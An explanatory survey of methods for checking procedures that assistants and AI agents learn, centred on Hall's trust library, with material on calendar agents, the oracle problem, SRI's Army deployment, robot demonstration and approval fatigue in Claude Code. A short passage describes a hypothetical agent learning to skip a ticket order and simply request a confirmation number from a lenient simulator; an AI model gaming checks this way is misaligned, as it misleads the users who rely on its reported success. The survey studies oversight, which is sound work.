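# Checking learned task knowledge before people rely on it: what each method covers and misses

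## Learned task knowledge and why trusting it is hard

Learned task knowledge is what a computer system has learned about how to carry out a kind of task, as opposed to what its developers wrote into it. Systems that have it include an office program that has learned how its user files expense reports, a robot that learned to stack cups from a person moving its arm, and an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools) with a stored note on how to install a program that is hard to install. Each piece of this knowledge is a procedure that specifies when to act, what to do and when to stop.

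In *Functional Knowledge Requirements for Interactive Task Learning*, Wray, Taatgen and colleagues count an activity as a task if it has a goal, has several separable steps, lasts minutes to hours, and can be explained or demonstrated by a human. Sending customised emails about an event qualifies, but earning a degree takes too long and recognising a face takes only one step. They argue that a personal assistant has to learn such tasks to be of much use, because the tasks are specific to the person who wants them done.

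*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the procedures that AI agents use, formally defines a procedure as S = (C, π, T, R). The condition C takes the current observation and goal and returns 1 if the procedure applies and 0 if it does not. The policy π uses the observation and the history so far to pick the next action. T returns 1 when it is time to stop, and R is the name and list of parameters that other software uses to call the procedure. Any of these parts can be wrong while the others are right.

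In *Trusting Your Assistant* (1996), Robert J. Hall, a computer scientist at AT&T Research, asked how a user can gain confidence that an acquired procedure will do its task in a way that fits the user's goals and priorities, and that it will fail gracefully when something goes wrong. He described the user's money, privacy and information as being at stake. *Formal trust building in the execution of partially trusted behaviors* (Hall, 1998), a patent on his method for approving a procedure's actions bit by bit, lists three requirements for any replacement for a human assistant: automation, trustworthiness, and extensibility, meaning that a user can hand over new and personal tasks. Researchers had worked hard on automation and extensibility but had paid little attention to trust. Extensibility makes the trust problem worse, because every new personal task adds a procedure that nobody has checked.

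AI agents have revived the question of whether to trust learned task knowledge. Many of them load skills, which are procedures stored outside the model as text or code. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) treats skills as untrusted code and argues that, until someone has verified a skill, a person must approve every irreversible step an agent takes with it. An agent that needs this much approval saves its user little work, so there is strong pressure to find an alternative.

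### An assistant that buys concert tickets

Hall's standard example is an assistant that buys tickets by telephone. It calls a ticket agency, asks questions through a speech synthesiser and takes the answers as key presses: 1 for yes, 0 for no, digits for a price. It asks whether the agency has the required number of seats in the grand tier, a balcony level, and orders them if they cost less than $100 in total. Otherwise it asks about orchestra seats, on the main floor, and orders those if they cost less than $50. After placing an order, it collects a confirmation number and authorises payment.

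### Where procedures come from, and the errors they bring

One way the assistant could have learned this procedure is from a demonstration, a recorded example of a person doing the task, from which the system generalises. Tessa Lau, a researcher at IBM, describes the difficulty as guessing which of infinitely many possible programs the user has in mind. Suppose the user records one call and takes two grand tier seats. The recording fits the rules "take the grand tier when it has room" and "take whatever the agency offers first" equally well. Hall grants that a user can trust the resulting program on the same or very similar inputs. Outside that range, the system relies on a generalisation that nobody has validated, and he saw the same weakness in programs that infer habits from watching a user's daily work. Jiang and colleagues describe the problem for present-day agents in terms of a trajectory,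 the record of one attempt with its observations, actions and results. The trajectory solved one instance of a task, and the system has to turn it into something that handles the whole class.

A user can also explain the task. Laird, Gluck and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Task Learning*, describe agents that learn through conversation. The teacher states the purpose of the task, when it is appropriate, what ends it and what constraints apply, and the agent asks about ambiguous instructions. The typical problems are ambiguity ("two tickets for Saturday" does not specify matinee or evening) and mistakes by the teacher. Laird and colleagues want agents to handle both, for example by simulating an instruction before acting on it, or by trying it out and letting the teacher correct the result, though trying out a ticket order costs money.

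People can also instruct agents in writing. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) gives the example of doctors who turn their diagnostic experience into treatment procedures for an agent to follow. It identifies scale as the main weakness, because writing and maintaining procedures by hand is slow. Jiang and colleagues add that plain-language procedures are easy to write and audit but leave room for interpretation, and that traditional software testing cannot verify them.

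In planning, the user states a goal in a formal language, usually logic, and a program derives a course of action from stored facts about the domain, without guessing from examples. The plan is guaranteed to meet the goal as stated. Hall objects that people find it hard to write a statement complete enough to cover every surprise during execution, and that a plan can satisfy the statement while violating a goal the user never wrote down. A planner whose goal is to have two tickets by noon, with access to the user's calendar, might cancel a dinner to free the evening.

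An agent can also practise and keep what works. Jiang and colleagues warn that without an outside check it may settle on a mediocre procedure, or on one that succeeds by exploiting quirks of the environment. Suppose the ticket assistant rehearses against a simulated agency that gives a confirmation number to any caller who asks for one. It could learn to skip the order and ask for the number. Much therefore depends on who decides whether an attempt succeeded. *Learning by Doing* (2026), a paper on a commercial product for agent skills, distinguishes outcomes with no evidence, outcomes reported by the agent itself, and outcomes independently confirmed by a tool, an authorised person or an external system. It does not count an agent's reflection on its own work as verification. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), a survey, offers some evidence that strict checking helps. It finds that skill collections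 with a real check on new entries usually do better than collections that admit whatever the agent proposes.

Copying a procedure from another user or a shared library takes the least work. The usual error is that the procedure doesn't fit the new user's situation. A ticket procedure copied from a friend, for example, would include the friend's spending limits and the key presses that the friend's agency expects. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) links gaps in execution to unclear prerequisites and poor adaptation to the task, and recommends that authors explain which parts of an example the next user must replace. Copying also exposes the user to deliberate harm, because one compromised skill in a shared repository affects every agent that uses it, as Jiang and colleagues point out.

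### What counts as correct, and who decides

However it was learned, a procedure may run smoothly and still do something other than what its user wanted. Validation means checking that a procedure does what its user wants. For programs that reason from stored expertise, Preece (1995), in *Validation of knowledge-based systems*, defined it as determining whether the system meets its users' requirements. Hall's standard of consistency with the user's goals and priorities is much the same. Verification means checking that a procedure meets a stated requirement, whether or not that requirement captures what the user wants. A specification is a precise written statement of what a procedure must or must not do.

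Reactive synthesis shows why verification does not replace validation. The technique automatically generates a program from a specification in temporal logic, a logic for statements about what holds always, next or eventually. The program is guaranteed to be correct with respect to that specification. But as *Validating the Correctness of Reactive Systems Specifications Through Systematic Exploration* explains, the specification may be wrong about the engineers' intention or the environment in which the program will run, so someone still has to validate it. Similarly, a proof could establish that the ticket assistant never orders more seats than its user requested, but the user would still have to decide whether that was the right property to prove.

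Both kinds of check need what software testers call an oracle, meaning a person, program or rule that decides whether a given behaviour was right. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function D from a sequence a of test activities (the inputs to a system and its observed responses) to true or false. Because D is partial, it may give no verdict on some sequences. They compare D with the ground truth G, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. D is sound if everything it accepts is right (D(a) implies G(a)), and complete if it accepts everything that is right (G(a) implies D(a)).

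Suppose a rule counts a ticket call as successful if it ended with a confirmation number. The rule is unsound, because the number may belong to an order for the wrong night. It is also incomplete, because it marks a call as a failure even when all the seats were over the limit and buying nothing was the right outcome. Barr and colleagues note that a judge cannot in general be both sound and complete, though a partly correct one is still useful. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* similarly treats oracles as heuristics, which help people decide but sometimes lead them to the wrong decision.

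Barr and colleagues also sorted 694 publications from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with judging programs against a formal specification, 245 with judges that testers derive from other material, such as an earlier version of the program, and 76 with obvious faults such as crashes. Only 56 dealt with cases where no automatic judge is available. Personal procedures probably belong in this last group more often than not, which leaves the user as the judge. This has some merit for validation, because the standard is what the user wants, and Barr and colleagues allow that a human judge could be both sound and complete if correctness is treated as subjective. But this assumes that the user sees what the procedure did and thinks about it each time, which is a lot to expect by the hundredth run.

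### Why a good record is weak evidence

Coverage is the share of relevant situations, or of a procedure's instructions, that a check has exercised. We can count the situations the ticket assistant may face when choosing seats. Grand tier seats may be affordable, too expensive or sold out. In the last two cases, the orchestra seats have the same three possibilities. That gives 1 + 2 × 3 = 7 patterns of answers before the assistant orders anything. A user who has watched ten faultless purchases of grand tier seats has seen only one of the seven. The count also leaves out anything not covered by these answers, such as an agency changing its telephone menu.

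Some of the assistants that Hall compared relied on users watching them work, on the theory that the longer users observe an assistant, the better they can predict it. Hall replied that such a user has no rigorous basis for predicting what it will do in an unseen case. The user is generalising from instances, much as the program did when it learned the task, and nobody has checked either generalisation. A record without errors is still a fair guide if next month's calls resemble last month's. The work on reactive synthesis draws on the observation that a defect often depends on the interaction of only a few features, so a modest set of situations can expose many faults. But a tester has to pick those situations deliberately, and ordinary use tends to repeat the common ones.

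An undemanding environment can also hide gaps in what an agent has learned. Laird and colleagues compare two agents that play chess. One has a physical board and must work out which moves are legal, when it may castle and whether the game is over. The other plays on a computer that lists the legal moves and detects the end of the game. The second agent can move at random without breaking a rule. It might even learn to play well without learning all the rules, and its wins would not show how it would perform on a physical board.

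People rely on commercial software even though it is open to the same doubts. Hall attributes this to its published specification and its many users who report problems. Testers can check the software against the specification, and the users together encounter far more situations than any one person would. A private procedure has neither a published specification nor a large pool of users. Its owner may be the only person who ever runs it, and learns of a fault by suffering the consequences.

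Developers can regain some assurance by restricting what users can build. In what Hall calls task formalization, a developer creates a set of building blocks for a domain, and users combine them into programs that are clear and relatively easy to validate. The blocks must be complete, correct and suitable for combining. Making them takes considerable effort, and each set covers only a narrow domain, so it tends to exclude the unusual personal tasks that make a learning assistant attractive.

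Adding knowledge or correcting an error changes what an assistant does, and Hall points out that either kind of change calls into question any trust based on informal past experience. Suppose the user changes the ticket procedure so that it asks about the orchestra first. The ten good calls were evidence about the old version. Most of the instructions are unchanged, but the user cannot easily tell which of the earlier observations still hold. Having to repeat all of them after each small repair would be a strong reason to leave faults alone. For agent skills, *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* recommends that authors state when a change calls for fresh validation. Jiang and colleagues warn that even an unedited skill that was safe when written may become unsafe when someone alters a web page that it navigates.

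### Four questions to put to any check

Someone deciding whether to rely on a procedure can ask four things about the check it has passed.

- Who or what judges correctness? It may be the user, a written specification, a test program or another AI model, and each can accept a wrong behaviour or reject a right one.
- What does the check examine? It may look at single actions, whole attempts, the text of the procedure or only the final result, and over some range of situations.
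- What does it leave unchecked? This includes situations that no test reached, and also wishes that nobody put into the standard of judgement.
- Where does it fail in practice? A method can be sound on paper and still depend on a user who reads every query, or on a specification that few people are able to write. Such failures usually come to light only when people use the method on real tasks.

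## Approving situations one class at a time: Hall's trust library

Hall was responding to researchers who expected users to gain trust in an assistant by watching it learn. Pattie Maes and Robyn Kozierok built assistants on this principle at the MIT Media Lab. *Learning Interface Agents* (1993) describes a mail clerk that learns how its user handles messages and a calendar manager that learns how its user answers meeting invitations. Both know very little at first and take over more work as they collect examples. Maes and Kozierok see this slow start as an advantage because an assistant with full powers from the start would leave its user feeling out of control, while gradual development gives the user time to work out how the assistant makes decisions. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, Maes said that trust "has to be earned, and that always takes time".

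### Watching an assistant learn

The calendar manager stores each situation in which its user acted, together with what the user did. Kozierok and Maes (1992), in *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings*, describe a situation by 32 features of the meeting, of any meetings it clashes with, and of the user's day and week. When an invitation arrives, the agent measures its distance from every stored situation, giving more weight to features that have gone along with the user's past choices. It predicts an action from the five nearest situations and calculates its confidence in the prediction:

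confidence = (1 − (d₁/n₁) ÷ (d₂/n₂)) × (n₁ + n₂)/5

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest situation in which the user took the predicted action, and n₁ is how many of the five situations show this action and lie within a fixed maximum distance. d₂ and n₂ are defined the same way for other actions, except that n₂ is at least 1. The agent replaces a negative result with 0.

If four of the five nearest situations are acceptances, the closest at distance 1, and the other is a refusal at distance 2, the confidence is (1 − (1/4) ÷ (2/1)) × 5/5 = 0.875. If the agent has only two situations within range, an acceptance at distance 1 and a refusal at distance 2, the confidence is (1 − 1/2) × 2/5 = 0.2, where the factor of 2/5 appropriately lowers the score for inexperience.

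The user sets two thresholds for each kind of action. Above the "tell-me" threshold, the agent suggests what to do. Above the higher "do-it" threshold, it acts without asking and records the action in a report the user can read later. Maes and Kozierok suggest higher do-it thresholds for actions that are harder to reverse. Users can also ask why the agent made a prediction, and it points to similar past situations.

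*Experience With a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes a related project at Carnegie Mellon University. Kozierok and Maes describe an early version of that system, which predicted the location, length and weekday of meetings. It abstracted general rules from the examples, while the MIT agent kept the examples themselves. Kozierok and Maes considered their confidence score an advantage over the Carnegie Mellon system because it could determine whether the agent suggested an action, performed it or stayed silent.

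They tested their own agents on an invented group of a professor, her director and six students. They gave each person a timetable and preferences, made up several months of meeting requests, and chose responses to fit. Each agent's first five predictions were essentially random. After that, errors became much rarer, and the agents' confidence in their wrong predictions stayed low. This is a fair sign that the learning worked, though invented people are probably more consistent than real ones. The test didn't measure trust, because nobody had to decide whether to let an agent manage their calendar.

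Hall objected, in reply to Maes's *Agents that reduce work and information overload* (1994), that watching an agent gives users no rigorous basis for predicting what it will do in unseen cases. The agent's confidence score doesn't give them that basis either, because it compares new situations with past ones only on the features the developers chose. Suppose a user has always accepted meetings on Thursday afternoons but now has to collect a child from school that day and hasn't put this in the calendar. The 32 features have the same values as last week, so the agent accepts the next invitation with the same confidence score as before. Raising the do-it threshold would do little to prevent this, because the score is high even though the decision is wrong.

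### Running a procedure under guard

Hall kept the gradual handover but replaced the user's general impression of the assistant with a list of situations the user has approved. He calls this list the trust library.

The method treats a procedure as a state machine. The ticket assistant's state consists of the values of several variables, such as its current goal, the number of tickets and the sentence it is speaking. An event, such as a key press at the agency's end or a hang-up, moves it to a new state. Hall calls the combination of a state and an event a "situation". The assistant acts by changing variables. For example, it orders tickets by changing the sentence it is speaking.

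In guarded execution, the assistant works out the entire new state before acting, and holds its speech and other outputs in a queue. It then checks the proposed change against the trust library. Each entry in the library has the form (s, e, v, x), which means that if the old state satisfies the description s and the event fits the pattern e, then the variable v should take the value of the expression x.

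The assistant may go ahead only if, for every variable in the new state, the library has an entry whose s and e fit the situation and whose x gives the value that the variable is about to take. This test would stop the assistant if it were about to say the right sentence but store the wrong number of tickets, an error that someone listening to the call would not notice.

When an entry is missing, the assistant falls back on a response the user chose before the run. A nearby user can choose what Hall calls an okay query, which displays the old state, the event and the proposed new state, and asks whether to proceed. For example, if the agency presses 1 to say it has grand tier seats, the query shows that the assistant proposes to move from the goal "Grand tier available?" to the goal "Grand tier price <= $100?", and to ask how much a ticket costs. Users who refuse can pick up the phone and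 finish the purchase themselves, or have the assistant play an announcement and hang up.

For unattended runs, the user can instead choose a safe abort, in which the assistant says "Cancel transaction" and hangs up. Hall concedes that this is conservative. He also notes that the fallback has to be trustworthy, and he expects a few standard ones to become common. However, a standard fallback may not suit every stage of a task. Hanging up is harmless while the assistant is asking about prices, but after the agency has accepted an order, it could leave the user with seats and no confirmation number.

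### From one situation to a class

Hall's assistant records every situation that was missing from the library. In a later session with the user, it works out for each one a class of situations in which the procedure would do the same thing. If the library held only single situations, the assistant would have to ask again about a quote of $41 after the user had approved the response to a quote of $40.

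It does this by sound scenario generalisation. Starting from the new value of a variable, the software works backwards through the rules that produced the value. It keeps the conditions that the rules tested and drops all other details of the call. Say the agency quotes $40 for an orchestra seat and the assistant orders it. The rules tested whether the number was at most 50 and whether the assistant's goal was to check the orchestra price. The result, which Hall calls a generalised fragment, has these parts:

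| Part of the entry | Content in the orchestra example |
|---|---|
| Event (e) | The agency enters a number |
| State and condition (s) | The goal is to check the orchestra price, and the number is at most 50 |
| Variable (v) | The sentence the assistant speaks |
| New value (x) | "I want", the number of tickets, "orchestra tickets. Enter total price" |

Hall (1998), in *Explanation-based Scenario Generation for Reactive System Models*, formally defines a backward step of this kind, called BackProp. Suppose an event e takes a model M from state s to state s′, and a property P′ holds in s′. BackProp returns an event pattern E and a condition P on the earlier state. From every state that satisfies P, an event that fits E, with parameters that also satisfy P, takes M to a state in which P′ holds.

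His example comes from telephone switching. The user at extension 1234 is idle, lifts the receiver and enters dialling mode. BackProp turns this into the general statement that any idle user who lifts the receiver enters dialling mode. It drops the extension number because no rule depended on it, but keeps the condition that the user was idle.

Hall points out that the condition P is sufficient but may not be necessary. The procedure may do the same thing in other situations that the fragment does not cover. This is a safe error for a trust library, since it leads to some extra queries for the user but doesn't extend an approval to situations where the procedure would act differently.

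The word "sound" refers only to what the program will do, not to whether the user wants it. A system that learns from a demonstration has to guess the program, but Hall's software already has the program and derives the fragment from it. From this derivation, the user can learn how the assistant will act in cases nobody has seen, which watching the assistant could not show, and then decide whether that behavior is acceptable.

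In the review session, the assistant skips any fragment equivalent to an entry already in the library and shows the user the rest. If the user accepts a fragment, it becomes a new entry. Each fragment accurately describes what the procedure does, so if the user rejects one, the procedure is faulty and someone has to correct it.

### The ticket run

Hall's worked example starts with an empty library and a user available to answer queries. The assistant has to buy one ticket. The agency offers a grand tier seat for $120, so the assistant asks about the orchestra and learns that a seat there costs $40. It places an order, and the agency enters a total price of $43 and a confirmation number. The assistant authorises the payment and hangs up. All 6 transitions in the call need an okay query, and the user approves each one.

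The user then starts a review session, and the assistant derives 26 generalised fragments from the call. There are more fragments than transitions because each fragment deals with one variable, and a transition may set several. The user accepts the first 18.

The nineteenth fragment covers what happens after the assistant places its order. The assistant asks for a confirmation number whatever total price the agency enters. The user approved this step during the call, when the total was $43, but the fragment shows that the assistant would have done the same at $4,300. The assistant checks the quoted ticket price against a limit but never checks the final total, so the agency could add any service charge. The user rejects this fragment and two others that reflect the same fault. Another 3 of the 26 are redundant because other fragments cover them, which leaves 20 approvals.

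Nothing had gone wrong in the call, and a person who only watched it would probably have trusted the assistant a little more afterward. The user of Hall's method found the fault without first encountering an agency that overcharges. This is the best evidence in the example for reviewing classes of situations as well as individual actions.

To repair the procedure, the user adds a rule to abandon the purchase if the total exceeds 1.1 times the number of tickets times the quoted price. The limit for a single $40 ticket is $44, so the $43 order would still go through.

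The repaired procedure is a new program, so strictly speaking the old library no longer applies to it. Hall's software therefore generalises each recorded situation again, using the rules of the repaired procedure, and compares the result with the old library. If it finds an equivalent entry, it carries the approval over without asking the user. Otherwise the user has to review the new fragment. In the example, all 20 approvals carry over, and the user only has to review the 3 fragments that had failed, which are now acceptable. Hall attributes the complete transfer to the simplicity of the repair. After a larger change, the user would presumably have to review more fragments.

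In the next run, the assistant buys two grand tier tickets at $95 each, for a total of $200. Only 1 of the 4 transitions needs a query, compared with all 4 if the library were empty. The assistant asks the user when the agency quotes $95, because the grand tier quote in the first call was above the limit and the user had not yet approved what happens when a quote is below it. The first call was for one ticket, but the earlier approvals also cover an order for two because the conditions did not include the number of tickets.

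Hall describes the procedure as ordering grand tier tickets if their total cost is less than $100, but the program compares the price of a single ticket with $100. The two rules give the same result for one ticket, but here the assistant buys two and spends $200. The new check on service charges doesn't catch this, because it allows up to 1.1 × 2 × 95 = $209. Hall doesn't mention the mismatch, which may just be loose wording in the patent. But if the user wanted what the description says, the assistant overspent by $100 after the user had reviewed the fragments and approved the $95 quote.

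The patent is also inconsistent about the limit for orchestra seats, which is $100 in the printed program and $50 in the description and the fragments. A query about a $40 seat would do little to help the user find such a mistake. The query displays the name of the current goal, which includes a limit, but that name is only a comment by whoever wrote the program. A generalised fragment shows the condition the program actually tests.

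### Finding the gaps and rehearsing them

As the user alternates between guarded runs and review sessions, queries become less frequent. A long period without queries could mean that the library is complete, or just that recent calls have been similar. Hall's software can distinguish these cases because the library consists of logical conditions, from which the software can calculate which situations have no entry. It presents those situations in a non-coverage report.

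The report in the ticket example has a line for each combination of an event type and a variable. Of 18 combinations, the library covers 6 completely, 6 partly and 6 not at all. The 6 uncovered combinations all involve the agency hanging up in the middle of a call, which has never happened. For the sentence that the assistant speaks after a key press, the library is missing the situations where the orchestra price is above $50 and where there are no orchestra seats. The user can see from the report that the assistant still needs its guard, and which calls to stage next.

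Working through single transitions also means fewer reviews. The assistant may meet seven patterns of answers about seats, four of which end without an affordable orchestra seat. A tester who tried whole calls would need to make all four, but the report lists only two missing situations for them, because the assistant responds to a sold-out orchestra in the same way whether the grand tier was sold out or too expensive.

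Some tasks leave no time for this gradual process because the user needs them only once or they have to work the first time. Hall proposes rehearsing these in a simulated environment, where the assistant's actions affect only simulated things. Guarded execution and review work as before, and the user then uses the resulting library for the real task. A simulated agency will give only the answers its author thought of. But the assistant is still guarded in the real call, so an answer outside the approved classes would lead to a query or an abort. A poor rehearsal therefore inconveniences the user more than it loses them money.

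### What the method needs from the procedure

According to Hall, the approach is independent of how the assistant acquired the procedure. However, it depends on the procedure's final form. Hall wrote the ticket example in BL.2, an experimental programming language, and software translated it into rules that specify which actions to take when a certain event occurs in a certain state. Sound generalisation works backwards through these rules.

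Many learned procedures have no such rules. The calendar manager that Maes and Kozierok built decides by measuring distances to stored examples. Someone could in principle derive the conditions under which it accepts a meeting, but they would involve weighted sums over 32 features and change as the agent added examples and recalculated the weights. An AI agent that follows a skill written in plain language suits Hall's method even less, because its next action depends on how a language model interprets the text. A user could still approve its actions one at a time, but the software could not prove that an approval extends to a class of similar situations.

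Even for rule-based systems, someone has to supply the logic. Hall's tools for engineers let a model use any function, such as one that searches a list of messages, if the engineer writes its code and states the axioms that the reasoning software needs. A person who wants concert tickets is unlikely to do this, so the assistant's developer would have to provide the functions in advance. That requires some of the effort that made ready-made building blocks unattractive.

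Hall (1995), in *Systematic incremental validation of reactive systems via sound scenario generalization*, developed the method to help developers validate systems such as telephone switches and traffic controllers, whose requirements are extremely hard to write down completely and correctly. Developers can read conditions and variables, but in the patent, users see much the same notation, with nested brackets and names such as STATE-VAR, and Hall assumes that they can judge it.

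The patent gives no evidence that they can. Hall's 26 fragments are an illustration. He wrote the procedure, the agency's answers and the user's decisions himself, including the acceptance of the first 18 fragments. The example shows that the steps fit together and that a generalised fragment can expose a fault that a good call hides. It does not show how many fragments a procedure of realistic size would produce, or how often people would approve a bad fragment.

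### What an approval covers, and whether people keep reading

The user alone judges correctness, and can decide case by case without first writing down everything that matters. This avoids the main difficulty of planning from a formal specification, but a fault gets through whenever the user fails to recognise it on the screen.

The check covers single transitions, grouped into classes, and includes the assistant's internal variables as well as what it says and does. It doesn't cover the combined effect of several transitions. If a user approved every step of the ticket purchase and then started the procedure twice by mistake, the assistant would buy two sets of tickets without leaving the approved classes. The check is also limited to what the program can represent. If a clerk quotes the price for Friday when the user wants Saturday, the assistant still receives a number below 50 and places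 the order. The non-coverage report wouldn't show the wrong night either, unless the program had a variable for the date.

In practice, this approach depends on the user's attention, and experience with coding agents suggests that attention fades. For a long time, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asked by default for permission before running commands or changing files. These requests resemble Hall's okay queries. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they are approving. Some users turn the requests off, which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations.

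Resilient Cyber's newsletter article *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites Anthropic data showing that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%. A high approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

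A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor, describes second-hand one that Anthropic ran. Human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), and its rate did not fall as sessions went on. Anthropic was using these results to justify a change to its own product. Mboizi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Makes Claude Code Auto Mode the Default for Paid Users* that automatic checks would replace many permission requests for Pro, Max and Team users from 14 August. Even so, the decline within sessions probably means that people were reading less carefully or that the later commands were harder to judge.

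Hall's design offers some protection against this kind of fatigue, because queries become rarer as the library grows and the review takes place after the call, when nobody is waiting. The same fault may also appear in several fragments, which gives the user more than one chance to catch it. If a user caught each of the three faulty ticket fragments with a probability of 13.6%, independently of the others, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.864³, or about 35%. This is only a rough indication of how much repetition could help, because reading fragments is different from reading commands, and someone who misses a fault once may well miss it again.

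However, a mistaken approval does more damage in Hall's system than wrongly permitting a single command once. A user who wrongly accepts a generalised fragment allows every situation in its class from then on, without further queries. The approval can also carry over to later versions of the procedure. Twenty approvals survived the ticket repair, and a mistaken one among them would have survived too.

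Larger units may hold people's attention better than single steps. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only about 3% of its permission requests, and infers that they read the plans and approve the requests without reading them. This would favour Hall's review sessions over his okay queries, since a fragment, like a plan, describes more than one action. But people may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, and a rejection for that reason is little evidence that they would spot a missing price limit. A plan in ordinary English is also much easier to read than a condition on state variables.

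## Reading and editing the learned procedure: SRI's military deployment

Hall's method shows users a procedure in fragments. SRI International, a research institute in California, built software that displays the whole procedure in a readable form and lets the user correct it. The US Army took the software to Iraq and Afghanistan in 2010. The work began in Personalized Assistant that Learns (PAL), a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, where the software automated desktop tasks.

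*Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick and colleagues, 2012) describes how SRI and the contractor General Dynamics moved this technology into Command Post of the Future (CPOF), software that lets staff at different command posts work on the same maps, tables and plans. CPOF was flexible but took a lot of clicking. After a significant event, such as the loss of an aircraft, staff made a storyboard, a visual summary with key details, graphics and recommended actions. Laying out the empty storyboard could take many minutes.

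### From one demonstration to a procedure

To automate this, someone builds a storyboard once while LAPDOG, SRI's learning program, records the actions. LAPDOG replaces specific values in the recording with parameters so the procedure works for other events. It also links actions that share data. For example, if one action produces a map and a later one uses it, the procedure passes the map from the first to the second. If the recording repeats a sequence of actions for several objects, LAPDOG replaces the repetitions with a loop.

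The recording doesn't show where some information came from. For example, a user might write a text message about an incident using details from a report. LAPDOG can infer which fields of the report the user drew on and make a message template from them. Otherwise, the user would have to type the message on every run.

Users were generally unwilling to demonstrate a task more than once, so LAPDOG had to learn from a single example, which SRI had not designed it to do. It therefore uses fixed rules to choose among the procedures that fit one recording. If a value could have come from several places, LAPDOG takes the most recent or most direct source. It reuses the output of an earlier action, if one fits, instead of asking for an input, and it picks a loop over a plain sequence. These guesses are reasonable, but any of them may be wrong for a particular task, and reading the procedure is one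 way to find out.

A procedure's readability depends on what the software records. When SRI recorded low-level changes to data, such as moving an item to the front of its container, the procedures were long and hard to understand. Recording actions as people describe them, such as centring a map on an object, took more programming but gave clearer procedures that also generalised better. *From Geek to Sleek* (Spaulding, Blythe and colleagues, 2009), which reports on an earlier deployment in a command system, also notes that users need help understanding and editing long procedures. SRI's prototype editor therefore checked procedures for problems caused by edits and suggested fixes. For example, if a user deleted the step that creates a map, a later step that centres the map would have no map to centre.

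### What the Army tested and what it fielded

The Army tried the software in an exercise in December 2008, and users strongly endorsed it. The Army assessed it again in May 2010 to decide whether to deploy it. During a three-week rotation at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, a unit preparing to go abroad had the software and a library of procedures that the unit had helped develop. The soldiers chose how much to use the software. They and the experienced observers who oversaw the exercise then answered questionnaires about how usable it was and whether it made operations more effective. The Army concluded that the software significantly improved the unit's work with CPOF and, in some situations, cut hours of work to minutes.

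This is evidence that the software was useful. The questionnaires did not measure whether a soldier could find a fault in a learned procedure.

In the first release, most soldiers could run procedures from the library, but only a small team of trained "library builders", drawn from support and training staff, could create or change them. Myers and colleagues explain that a badly taught procedure could damage critical data, and that most soldiers learned CPOF informally on the job, which rarely taught them enough to foresee what a program would do. The Army had also asked for the software sooner than planned, and the interactive editor was among the features left for a later release.

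Over about six months, a team visited each installation for two to five weeks to train staff and adapt the library to the unit's own processes. Units could get a requested change in days or weeks, while CPOF's normal release cycle took 18 months. The storyboard procedure spread by word of mouth. A more complex workflow for managing reports of significant events was used much less, partly because everyone involved had to switch to it at once. The deployment is therefore good evidence that trained staff can maintain learned procedures for others, but it provides little evidence of whether the people who rely on a procedure can check it by reading.

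### Explanations and automatic checks

A list of steps doesn't explain why each step is there. *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants that Learn* (McGuinness, Glass and colleagues, 2007) describes ICEE, a system that explains what CALO, a personal software assistant, is doing and what it has learned. A software wrapper extracts relevant information from the program carrying out the task. ICEE then builds a formal justification for what the assistant is doing and converts it into an explanation users can follow. For a storyboard, the explanation might be that the assistant is opening a certain table because the next step needs it, and that this step came from another unit's demonstration. The user would then have a reason to check whether it is the right table.

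McGuinness and colleagues want explanations to instil trust that the assistant's task knowledge reflects standard practice and that the assistant is applying it appropriately. But an accurate explanation can make a step sound right even if the user wouldn't want it. Explanations also don't cover necessary steps that nobody taught the assistant.

Software can detect some omissions itself. In the 1990s, Yolanda Gil's group developed EXPECT, a system for acquiring knowledge from users. EXPECT has explicit descriptions of the task and the domain, so it can compare what the task requires with what users have supplied and identify what is missing. For example, if a procedure compares the prices of two kinds of seat and the system has no way to find one of the prices, it can detect the gap without any information about what the user wants.

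SRI planned related safeguards for later CPOF releases. Checks on permissions and data types would identify procedures likely to fail, and another check would catch loops that repeat unusually often, a possible sign that someone was misapplying the procedure. Because all these checks compare parts of a procedure with each other or with general rules, they would miss a step that fits the rest of the procedure but sends the storyboard to the wrong commander.

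### Demonstrated robot actions on a screen

Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues, in *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations*, let users read and edit what they had taught a two-armed robot. The user moves the robot's arms by hand and saves a series of poses. The robot stores each pose relative to the nearest object it has detected, or relative to its own base if no object is close. A pose saved next to a cup therefore moves with the cup, even though the user may have meant a fixed spot on the table.

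A screen shows each pose as a model of the robot's gripper, numbered in order, with a yellow arrow pointing to the object the pose depends on. The user can choose a different object from a menu, move or delete a pose, or remove an object from the robot's list.

Ten people aged 19 to 26 programmed the robot to move a sponge, pick up a plate with both arms and drop blocks into a box. All ten succeeded at all three tasks, though most needed several attempts. A researcher later ran each program with the objects in five new arrangements. On average, the programs worked in 4 of the 5 arrangements for the sponge, 2.8 for the plate and 3.9 for the blocks. An expert's programs worked in 4, 5 and 4, so the robot could do much better with the plate.

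The most common cause of failure was a pose tied to the wrong object. For example, two participants had tied the plate's destination to its starting position, so when the plate started somewhere else, the robot would put it down in the wrong place. The mistake was visible on the screen, and participants could have fixed it using the menu. But they had tried their programs in only one arrangement, where the mistake made no difference, and the researchers think they were probably unaware of it. The instructions had asked them only to work until they were satisfied, and didn't mention new arrangements.

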